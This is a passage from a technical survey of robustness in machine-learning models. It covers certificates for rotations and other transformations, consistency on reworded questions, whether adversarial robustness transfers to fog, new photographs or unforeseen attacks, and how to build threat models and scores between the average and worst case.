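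To get round this, Li and colleagues rotate the picture to many sampled angles and calculate an upper limit on how much it can change between one sampled angle and the next. They then use pixel-noise certificates to cover the angles in between. A grid search isn't enough, because a network could fail at an angle between two points on the grid. The method certified 30.4% of ImageNet pictures against all rotations of up to 30 degrees. For comparison, Engstrom and colleagues' network trained on the worst of ten scored 61% against a grid of rotations alone. The two figures give only a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because the networks differ and a grid search gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit.

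Zoom blur and pixelation have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a network to imitate them in the form

$$T(x,\theta) \approx H\big(F_1(\theta)+F_2(x)\big)$$

F₁ encodes the strength of the transformation, F₂ encodes the picture, and H turns the sum into the altered picture. Because strength enters by addition, the developer can add random noise at that point and derive a certificate much as for brightness. Strictly, the certificate covers only the imitation, but Hao and colleagues also derive a limit on the effect of the difference between the imitation and the real transformation, and consider it negligible in practice.

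### Whether anyone can specify similarity of meaning

Each of these certificates covers one kind of change, or a combination the developer named in advance, but people ignore far more kinds of change than anyone has listed. Because nobody has a general formula for similarity of meaning, Mangal and colleagues conclude that nobody can certify robustness to all changes that preserve meaning, and that certificates based on a second network's measure of similarity would be unreliable. They add that methods for certifying robustness to rotation still put the angle in a norm ball, so they regard norms as the basis for certifying other kinds of change too.

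Gilmer and colleagues agree that there is no obvious function for deciding whether a transformation preserves content. They add that some of the best measures of image similarity rely on neural networks, which are themselves what is being tested. But in practice they recommend the same test as for security, which is to measure accuracy on families of harmless transformations that the developers left out of training.

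The two positions are compatible because a proof must cover every member of a precisely defined set, while a test needs only some members, which people can check one at a time. Mangal and colleagues' argument therefore rules out a certificate for the whole goal, but researchers can still measure progress towards it. Certificates also need not be limited to small pixel changes, as the proofs for brightness and shifts show.

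Leaving some families of transformations out of training matters because a network can often learn any particular transformation it trains on. For example, Gilmer and colleagues note that networks trained on CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out programs, read that text better than people do. Suppose a classifier trains on rotated, noisy and dark pictures and gets 90% of new pictures with those changes right. If it also gets 88% right in fog, which it has never seen, it has probably learned something general about the objects, but if it gets 55%, it has mostly learned the three transformations.

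The result depends on which family the tester leaves out of training. Fog, for example, is a weak test for a network trained on haze. Gilmer and colleagues also warn that the method is not a complete solution against an intelligent attacker, who would look for the worst fog rather than a typical one. They recommend it as a limited measure that is more reliable than worst-case scores, because attempts to find the worst case had often failed.

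### Reworded questions

For language models, testers can change a question's wording or details. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The question writers made the variants by renaming things, reordering clauses or changing a picture's layout, while keeping the reasoning and difficulty the same. The correct answer could change, for example if the new picture had more mugs. Rotating a picture of a pig never changes its correct label, but here a model has to respond to the changes that affect the answer as well as ignore those that don't.

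Each model answered every question six times. If c_j is the number of correct answers to question j, a family's score is

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

This is the chance that, if we draw four of the six answers to each of the four questions at random, all sixteen are correct. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers right scores only 1/3 for the family, because two-thirds of the draws include the wrong answer.

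The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the family score, which requires correct answers to all four versions of a question. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. Repetition made little difference, as it answered 97.5% of questions correctly four times out of four, but its family score was 92.4%. Weaker models lost much more, and the lowest family score was 18.6%.

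If a model lacked the ability that a family tests, it would probably fail several of the four questions. But among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question. Kelly and colleagues therefore attribute most failures to inconsistency, not to a missing ability. However, different models often failed on the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same question but little trouble with the other three. Reviewers had checked that the questions were equivalent, but one that nearly every model has trouble with may be harder in a way people do not notice.

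In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail the writers had changed. Such a model is too insensitive, like the digit classifiers that still answered "3" after the picture had become a 5.

Pictures caused most of the errors. The nine best models had family scores of 83% to 97% on text alone and 64% to 89% on questions with pictures. Extra reasoning helped little on questions with pictures. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual questions fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The scores are not comparable with those on ImageNet-C, which uses damaged copies of pictures while these questions do not, but they suggest that vision remains a weak point of leading models in late 2026.

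The scores probably exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because the writers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models got wrong. Most of the tested models, including all the strongest, came out after the writers finished the questions, which reduces this bias without removing it.

It is also unclear how people would do on the same measure. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one try, but Kelly and colleagues did not give them the variants or ask them anything twice. If people's errors were independent, they would get four such questions in a row right only about 68% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because people tend to repeat their mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found this when it later repeated everyday reasoning questions that people had got wrong. It also found similar inconsistencies in people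 and language models. A score below 100% therefore does not by itself show that a model generalises less well than a person.

### A threat model for semantic generalisation

The tester picks the inputs here, standing in for the variety of the world. The perturbation set consists of several families of meaningful transformations, such as rotations, weather, drawings and rewordings. For a family k, let T_k be the transformation, Θ_k the range of settings that keeps the meaning, and y_k(x, θ) the correct answer after the change. The tester can then report an average and a worst case:

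$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,k,\theta}\,\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_k(x,\theta)) = y_k(x,\theta)\big]$$

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\min_{k,\,\theta\in\Theta_k}\mathbf{1}\big[f(T_k(x,\theta)) = y_k(x,\theta)\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average is appropriate for natural changes, ideally weighted by how often they occur where the system is used. When a developer wants the model to handle every version that a person can handle, or expects an attacker to make any change that preserves the content, the worst case is appropriate. The worst-case measure gets stricter as the tester adds families of changes or tries more settings, so two models' scores on it are comparable only if the tester searched equally hard for both.

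People should set the range of each transformation by labelling examples near its limits. For example, if several of them can't recognise a pig in the thickest fog, that fog is too thick. When a transformation has only a few parameters, as rotation does, the tester should search a grid of values instead of relying on gradients.

The tester should keep some families of changes out of training and report scores on them separately. If a developer adds snow to the training data and accuracy in snow rises from 60% to 85%, while accuracy on drawings stays at 50%, the model has learned to handle snow, but the improvement has not carried over to drawings. Once developers know which families the tester holds out, they may train on those too, so the tester needs to keep some private or replace them from time to time.

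## Does robustness for one goal carry over to another?

Researchers have worked far more on robustness within norm balls than on robustness to fog, rotations or reworded questions, so it matters whether that work helps with other goals. A common defence is that norm-ball robustness is necessary for those goals, though not sufficient. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues accepted that a model can be robust inside a norm ball and still fail against a realistic attacker, but thought that a model that fails inside the ball will "almost certainly" fail against realistic attackers too. Mangal and colleagues call norm-ball robustness a minimal requirement for using models safely where security is critical, and the "bedrock" of other kinds of robustness.

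Gilmer and colleagues see less value in norm-ball robustness. They write that increasing it "has no clear relationship to security" unless the defender knows what the attacker can and cannot do. They add that the best norm-ball defences essentially train on the score used to test them, and that the benefit does not seem to extend to other attacks.

The dispute mixes two questions. One is whether a model that fails within a small ball around an input must also fail against a realistic attacker, and the other is whether training against perturbations in that ball improves anything outside it. Robustness within the ball could be necessary for security even if improving it does nothing to stop other attacks.

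### When failing in the ball means failing elsewhere

If an attacker can submit every picture in the ball, plus others, the answer to the first question follows from the definition of a maximum:

$$S_{\text{ball}}(x)\subseteq S_{\text{attacker}}(x)\;\Rightarrow\;\max_{x'\in S_{\text{attacker}}(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\;\ge\;\max_{x'\in S_{\text{ball}}(x)}L(\theta,x',y)$$

Someone who uploads files to a photo filter controls every pixel. If the filter's robust accuracy within a norm ball is 45%, it cannot do better than 45% against an uploader who starts from the same pictures, knows the filter and searches well for changes that fool it. The same argument applies to any other set of pictures the attacker can upload, including foggy or noisy ones, so norm-ball robustness is only one of many necessary conditions for security.

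The argument fails when the attacker cannot produce the images in the norm ball. Mangal and colleagues concede that the norm-ball threat model overstates attackers' power by assuming they have complete control over the input. A person who puts stickers on a road sign lacks that control, since the light, distance and camera also affect each pixel.

When the concern is safety, no attacker is searching the perturbation ball for the worst image, and chance rarely produces it. An error inside the ball is therefore a sign of danger only if models with such errors also make mistakes on inputs that arise without an attacker.

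### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that they do. Suppose a tester adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers, the nearest error lies at a distance of

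$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This is the formula for randomised smoothing with p = 1 − μ, but here it predicts the distance to the classifier's own nearest error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1% on noisy copies of an image, the nearest error is about 0.23 away in straight-line distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the noisy copies themselves are about 5.5 away, more than 20 times as far.

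Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the prediction. For a photograph of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 caused an ImageNet network to misclassify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could cause any error found one at 0.024, so the errors that appear in noise do not always indicate how close the nearest error is.

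A theorem about the normal distribution strengthens the link. For a given error rate in noise, the errors are furthest from a typical noisy picture when a flat boundary separates them from the correct answers. Five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to this limit, so pushing their errors further away would require far fewer errors. At a fixed noise level, doubling the distance from its value at a 1% error rate means cutting the rate to about 1.6 in a million.

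Training for one kind of robustness should therefore help with the other, and to some extent it does. Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and another trained on noisy images, on the image corruptions in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. Both did better overall than an ordinary network. Adversarial training helped most with blur, and training on noise helped most with noise. But both networks did much worse than the ordinary one on images with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one.

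Even when training improves robustness, the gain can be fragile. An ImageNet network trained on noisy pictures got 57% right under the strongest noise. It got 10% right on the published versions of the same noisy pictures, which differ only by compression that people can barely see.

The connection with noise does give testers an easy way to check a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that others had already broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. The defences' developers could have found the problem with this test, without designing a new attack.

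Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied both kinds of error on an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary errors clustered near the true boundary between classes, on pictures that also seem harder for people, while adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the attack to pictures that the task itself could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with noise had a similar effect, which fits Ford and colleagues' account. But a developer who studied only the ordinary errors would have missed the adversarial errors far from the boundary.

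### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

If nearby errors follow from rare ones, developers might hope to remove both by making models extremely accurate. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) examined how accurate a model would have to be in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. The model had to decide whether a point in 500-dimensional space lay on a sphere of radius 1 or on one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

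They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points along the sphere, which never changes the right answer. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that in many dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. In n dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Suppose all the errors form a cap around the north pole. To cover 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so most points are close to its edge. Any other arrangement with the same total area brings the errors closer on average. If μ is the error rate, the average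 distance to the nearest error is therefore at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For n = 500, this gives 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.25 at one in 100 million, so reducing the error rate by a factor of a million makes the nearest error only 2.5 times as far away.

Perfect accuracy would remove the problem, and a simpler network reached it on this task with unlimited training data. When trained on only a million points, the same network still made no errors in 20 million trials, but most of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were wrong. Their effects cancel out for a random point, but an attacker can move the point in a direction where they don't.

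The argument applies to points spread evenly over a sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extends it towards images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. But natural images are not spread evenly. MNIST digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues used this to construct a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of digits but lies 6.59 away from a digit on average. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. So in principle, a developer could move the errors about five times further away without reducing their number.

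Adversarial training can therefore improve norm-ball robustness while ordinary accuracy falls, as it did on CIFAR-10. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice. The result still shows that a model can make no errors on millions of random test inputs even when almost every one of them is close to an input it gets wrong.

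### New photographs of the same things

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and simulated fog, helps with unaltered photographs. The researchers ran 204 ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions, including ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that some of them had earlier helped collect to reproduce the original ImageNet test. People do about equally well on the old and new sets, but networks do worse on the new one.

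A more accurate network usually does better on both sets, which can make it look more robust than it is. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here β is the accuracy expected on the new photographs from an ordinary network with the same accuracy on the old ones. If ordinary networks that score 76% on the old set score about 64% on the new one, a network that scores 76% on the old set and 66% on the new one has an effective robustness of about two points.

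Among networks not trained in the ordinary way, effective robustness to norm-ball attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = −0.05). For effective robustness to artificial damage such as blur and noise, the correlation was 0.24. A developer would therefore have learned almost nothing from a network's norm-ball score about how well it performs on new photographs.

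The results were better on two other tests. One used sets of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people, and scored each network on the frame in each set that it handled worst. Such a set is close to a natural version of the norm ball. Adversarially trained networks beat expectations by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But among networks of one common design, they still scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points lower than the same networks without the training, because they had lost so much ordinary accuracy.

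The other test, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network scored 22.7 points higher than expected on this test, while its undefended counterpart scored 5.7 points higher than expected. That is a real gain in semantic generalisation, though it comes from a single network. Taori and colleagues also warn against using their findings to dismiss research on adversarial examples, which they consider a security problem whether or not the benefits carry over.

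### From one attack to another

For security, the more direct test is whether a defence against one kind of change also stops another. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. Its accuracy was 71.0% against those changes, but 8.7% when the attacker could choose either them or a small rotation and shift. On MNIST, the corresponding network's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 0.2%.

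Training against several kinds of change at once worked better, but made networks somewhat less robust to each kind than training against that kind alone. Tramèr and Boneh tried this with the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Results from separately trained networks suggest that one CIFAR-10 network could reach 66.2% accuracy against an attacker who picks either kind, if the two defences did not interfere. The best they achieved was 61.1%. On MNIST, a network trained against three norms reached only about 50%, partly because it learned to make gradients uninformative instead of becoming robust.

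They use an artificial task to show how such a conflict can arise. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the right answer (+1 or −1), and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then has a mean of 300 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is correct about 99.9% of the time.

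An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can reverse the lean of all the weak features while barely affecting the strong one. An attacker limited to a total change of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can lower the sum of the weak features only from 300 to 298. A classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature to withstand small changes everywhere, and on the weak ones to withstand a large change in one place. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attackers, no classifier does better on this task than one that always gives the same answer. They also prove a similar, slightly weaker result for pixel changes and rotations. Real images are more complicated, so the proof does not establish that the conflict is inevitable for them.

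Attackers can also combine methods. The best CIFAR-10 network trained against both pixel changes and rotations scored 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one for each image, and 56.0% when they could combine weaker versions of both. On MNIST, the score fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested networks on six attacks that the developers had not trained against, including worst-case fog, snow and warping. Their score compares a network's accuracy under each attack with the best accuracy achieved by training directly against that attack, with 100 meaning the two are roughly equal. An ordinary network scored 14.0, and training against pixel changes of up to 4/255 raised this to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32/255 made the network more resistant to pixel changes but lowered its score to 31.8. Training with the ℓ2 norm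 gave the highest score, 50.7.

Norm-ball training therefore helps against some attacks outside the ball, which counts against the view that it has no clear link to security. But beyond a certain point, better norm-ball scores came with less protection against attacks outside the ball.

Robustness can carry over better when the ball is defined by a different distance. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, measured how far apart two images are by comparing the activity they produce inside a neural network, a distance that agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. They trained a classifier on the worst images within a limit on this distance, then tested it against the most effective of five other attacks on each image. Although it had been trained on none of the five attacks, its accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after training with the ℓ2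 norm and 0.5% with the ℓ∞ norm. This supports Mangal and colleagues' claim that methods for norm balls are a basis for other kinds of robustness, since the new set is still a ball, drawn around the network's activity instead of the pixels. However, an attack designed for the new distance reduced the accuracy of the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4%.

### Larger models and more data

In a 2023 revision of the paper on unforeseen adversaries, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues tested newer and larger networks against eight attacks that distort images in different ways, such as by warping them or overlaying wood grain. They checked with human participants that the distorted images kept their meaning. The attackers had full knowledge of each network.

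| Network | Norm-ball training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy within 4/255 | Average accuracy under the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-base | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | None | 86.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, extra data | None | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
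| DINOv2, large | None | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that norm-ball robustness is not necessary for robustness to unforeseen attacks. Attacks within the small ball fooled the large ConvNeXt-V2 networks on every image, but under the eight attacks these networks did better on average than either defended ResNet-50. Progress on ordinary benchmarks had also improved worst-case performance somewhat.

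The last column averages over the eight attacks, but a real attacker would choose the most effective one. The attack that alters an image's JPEG encoding succeeded on every image against the ConvNeXt-V2 network with extra data. The ConvNeXt network with norm-ball training had 2.5% accuracy against an attack that overlays coloured shapes. DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of images, had at least 14.2% accuracy against every attack. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that norm-ball robustness is necessary for a good average over attacks, but it does not refute the set-inclusion argument.

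Taori and colleagues found that training on more data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, but that the gains were small and uneven. The best case on ImageNetV2 reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. One network trained on 300 times the usual amount of data showed no gain. Training networks on only part of the usual dataset lowered their accuracy but did not change their effective robustness, so larger datasets may help more because of their variety than their size.

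Images that fool one model can also fool a better one less often. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Such improvement hinders an attacker who relies on a fixed list of difficult photographs, but not necessarily one who can search for new errors in the new model.

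Mangal and colleagues argued in 2023 that scale would not solve adversarial robustness, because adversarial examples lie away from natural images, so more natural images would not cover them. The zeros in the table fit this argument, though DINOv2's 15.3% is a partial exception. Scaling up adversarial training does help, but Bartoldson and colleagues expect the gains to be slow.

Results from 2026 suggest that average and worst-case behaviour often improve together in language models. On the reworded questions of *Humanity's First Exam*, the most accurate models were much more consistent across variants than weaker ones. Newer models also resist prompt injection better, even over many attempts, but developers train specifically against such attacks, so model size and data don't explain all of the improvement.

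### Which transfers have support

Below, a transfer counts as supported or contradicted if at least one experiment or proof directly addresses it, and as untested if none of the studies discussed so far measured it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers that are several years old.

| From | To | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity: failure in the ball | Security: failure against an attacker who controls every pixel | Supported | Set inclusion |
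| Local sensitivity: failure in the ball | Security: failure against an attacker who can alter only the physical object | Untested | Attacks on real cars did not compare the two |
| Local sensitivity: training in the ball | Security: unforeseen attacks | Supported, up to a point | Score rose from 14.0 to 42.3, then fell to 31.8 |
| Local sensitivity: training in the ball | Semantic generalisation: worst-case rotations and shifts | Contradicted | 8.7% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on MNIST |
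| Local sensitivity: training in the ball | Semantic generalisation: noise and blur | Supported | Ford and colleagues |
| Local sensitivity: training in the ball | Semantic generalisation: fog and low contrast | Contradicted | 55.3% against 85.7% at the lowest contrast |
| Local sensitivity: robustness in the ball | Semantic generalisation: new photographs | Contradicted | Correlation of −0.05 on ImageNetV2 |
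| Local sensitivity: training in the ball | Semantic generalisation: paintings and sculptures | Supported by one network | 5.7 points better than its undefended counterpart |
| Local sensitivity: robustness in the ball | Safety of a whole system in real use | Untested | Robustness checks helped in simulations |
| Semantic generalisation: training on noise | Local sensitivity | Supported, moderately | Ford and colleagues |
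| Semantic generalisation: better general-purpose networks | Local sensitivity | Contradicted | 0.0% for large ConvNeXt-V2 networks |
| Semantic generalisation: better general-purpose networks | Security: average over unforeseen attacks | Supported | 17.7–27.7%, against 1.6% for ResNet-50 |
| Safety: very few errors on random inputs | Security | Contradicted | The two spheres, and KataGo's defeats |
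| Security: defences against known attackers | Safety: rare failures without an attacker | Untested | None |

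## Deriving a threat model from the goal

Robustness for one goal often does not carry over to another, so researchers need a test that fits their own goal. Carlini and colleagues contrast two teams that need very different evaluations. One wants to protect a particular spam filter, whose model the spammers cannot access, and the other wants to measure the worst-case robustness of a self-driving car's vision.

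Suppose a carmaker has to choose between two road-sign readers. Reader A mislabels 0.5% of ordinary photographs of signs in dry weather, and reader B, which had adversarial training, mislabels 1.5%. When a tester searches a norm ball around each photograph for the worst version, A fails on 90% of the photographs and B on 40%. The carmaker cannot tell from these figures alone which reader to buy.

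### Six questions

The carmaker can build a threat model by answering six questions in order:

1. Who or what picks the input? It could be a vandal, the weather or a tester.
2. From which set? A vandal can put stickers on a sign but cannot set each pixel of the camera's image.
3. Knowing what? A vandal may have bought the same car to practise on, whereas rain falls without regard to the reader's weaknesses.
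4. How many tries? Someone who practises in private can discard hundreds of failed designs before touching a real sign.
5. What counts as a failure? Misreading a stop sign matters more than misreading a parking sign.
6. How do failures add up? The carmaker could count them, weight them by harm, or ask whether any version of a sign causes one.

The answer to the fifth question depends on the application. For example, Carlini and colleagues point out that the defenders of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, compares a robot that spills water in a laboratory with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The mistake is the same, but the spill in the home can do more harm.

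The sixth question can matter as much as the choice of attack. Commercial cars keep the signs they detect in memory, and Wang and colleagues calculated that this can make the success rates for hiding a real sign and for making a false one appear differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. They also found that some refinements that seemed to raise an attack's success rate by over 20 points raised it by only about one point once they accounted for the car's memory.

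| Question | Security | Safety | Local sensitivity | Semantic generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what picks the input? | Someone who gains from errors | The surroundings | A tester | Nature, or a tester standing in for it |
| From which set? | Anything that still serves the attacker's purpose | Situations within the operating conditions | A norm ball too small to change the true label | Families of changes that keep the meaning |
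| Knowing what? | How the defence works, and sometimes the whole model | Nothing, but a tester looking for failures may know everything | Everything | Nothing for natural changes, everything for a worst-case search |
| How many tries? | As many as the attacker can afford | As many as there are uses of the system | As many as the computing budget allows | A sample, or a full grid if the change has few settings |
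| What counts as a failure? | The attacker gets what they wanted | The whole system does harm | The output changes | The answer is wrong for the changed input |
| How do failures add up? | Attacker's cost per success, or chance of at least one success | Frequency times harm | Share of inputs with any failure in the ball | Average over a sample, sometimes the worst version |

A tester measuring local sensitivity doesn't have to fix epsilon in advance. Carlini and colleagues mention that the tester can instead use the average distance from an input to its nearest error as the score.

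### Between the average and the worst case

A tester who changes a photograph of a sign in many ways gets a different loss for each version. The tester can score the model by the average loss, the highest loss, or something between them.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, cover the range with a single formula:

$$\|L\|_k = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(x+\delta,y)^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}$$

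Here δ is a change to the input x, μ is the distribution of those changes, and L is the loss. With k = 1, the formula gives the average loss. As k grows, high losses count for more, and in the limit only the highest one counts. Suppose a sign reader has a loss of 0.1 on 99% of the changes and 10 on the other 1%. The formula gives about 0.2 at k = 1, 1.0 at k = 2, 6.3 at k = 10 and 9.5 at k = 100.

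At high values of k, nearly all of the score comes from changes that random sampling rarely finds. Rice and colleagues therefore used a sampling method that moves through the norm ball and gradually concentrates on regions of high loss. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at k = 1,000, it gave an estimate of 4.99, while plain random sampling gave 1.22. They compared networks with three kinds of training, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1:

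| Training | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Lower loss is better. The network trained on random changes has the lowest loss at k = 1 and k = 10, and the adversarially trained network has the lowest from k = 100 upwards. A researcher who reported only one column could make either network look better.

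Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that k is hard to choose because it has no clear practical meaning. They instead tolerate errors on a small share ρ of the changes, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}\Big[\Pr_{\delta}\big(f(x+\delta)\neq y\big)>\rho\Big]$$

A photograph counts as a failure only if the model f mislabels more than a share ρ of its altered versions. If ρ is 1%, a photograph of a sign counts as a failure when f mislabels 2% of its altered versions, but not when f mislabels 0.5%.

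Ignoring even a tiny share of the changes can make the task much easier. Robey and colleagues proved this for two classes whose inputs follow bell curves in d dimensions. If the ignored share ρ is fixed above zero, the lowest error that a classifier with a flat boundary can reach under their rule approaches the lowest possible ordinary error, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. At ρ = 0, the gap need not shrink. A worst-case change always points straight at the boundary between the classes, which a random change almost never does when d is large.

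Robey and colleagues' training method draws random changes to each image and concentrates on the share ρ with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, their network labelled 93.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 88.6% of images passed the test at ρ = 1%. The corresponding figures for an adversarially trained network were 84.4% and 82.3%. But under an attack that searched the ball, their network's accuracy was 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for the adversarially trained one.

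*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 networks and found instead that adversarial training usually gives more robustness to random changes than methods designed for them, though it lowers ordinary accuracy. The disagreement is partly about which images to count. *PRBench* scores only images that the network labels correctly before any change, on the grounds that a stable wrong answer is not robustness. On one CIFAR-10 network design, 98.0% of these images passed at ρ = 1% after adversarial training, compared with 92.6% after training with Robey and colleagues' method and 89.8% after ordinary training.

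Multiplying each figure by the network's ordinary accuracy gives the share of all test images that the network classified correctly both before the changes and under at least 99% of them. This reverses the order: adversarial training gets about 82.2%, Robey and colleagues' method 83.2% and ordinary training 85.2%. Adding random noise to the training images does best, at 89.4%. A carmaker that wants signs read correctly should count all the images, though counting only those classified correctly before the changes is enough to measure whether correct answers are stable.

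Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) combine the two approaches in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They train on adversarial examples but give the most extreme ones less weight. Each example's weight is proportional to e^(−cL), where L is its loss and c is a constant. With c = 1 and two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the first gets 88% of the weight and the second gets 12%. The researchers report that this weighting consistently improves robustness to random changes. It would be risky against an attacker who searches for the extreme examples.

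The average suits semantic generalisation when the changes are natural and all errors are about equally serious. The worst case suits local sensitivity. Tolerating a share ρ suits safety best, because engineers can set ρ from the failure rate they will accept. However, random pixel noise is no substitute for real weather, and a ρ of 1% is far too lenient for a car. Scores with a high k give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so they may also suit safety if the loss reflects harm.

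For security, whether to focus on the average case, the worst case or something in between depends on the attacker's knowledge and number of tries. An attacker with one blind try succeeds at the average failure rate, while an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited search comes close to finding the worst case. If the attacker gets n blind tries, the tolerated share of inputs that cause failures has to be well below 1/n.

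### When only some inputs are attacks

Even a system with real attackers usually handles many ordinary inputs too. If attacks make up a share q of all inputs, the overall error rate is

$$\text{risk} = (1-q)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,e_{\text{attacked}}$$

Suppose attackers could make the norm-ball changes to the invented readers' inputs. If 1% of inputs were attacks, A would make errors on about 1.4% of all inputs and B on 1.9%. At 5%, the figures would be 5.0% for A and 3.4% for B. The readers are equally good when B's extra ordinary errors cancel out its advantage under attack:

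$$(1-q)\times 1\% = q\times 50\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\tfrac{1}{51}\approx 2\%$$

Goodfellow's break-even share of 7.1% comes from a real comparison of this kind, which Gilmer and colleagues reproduce. It compares three image classifiers, one undefended, one defended with ALP and one with M-PGD, against an attacker who took ten steps within an ℓ∞ ball. ALP starts to beat no defence when attacks make up 7.1% of inputs. M-PGD was never the best choice, although it made fewer ordinary errors than ALP and fewer errors under attack than the undefended model.

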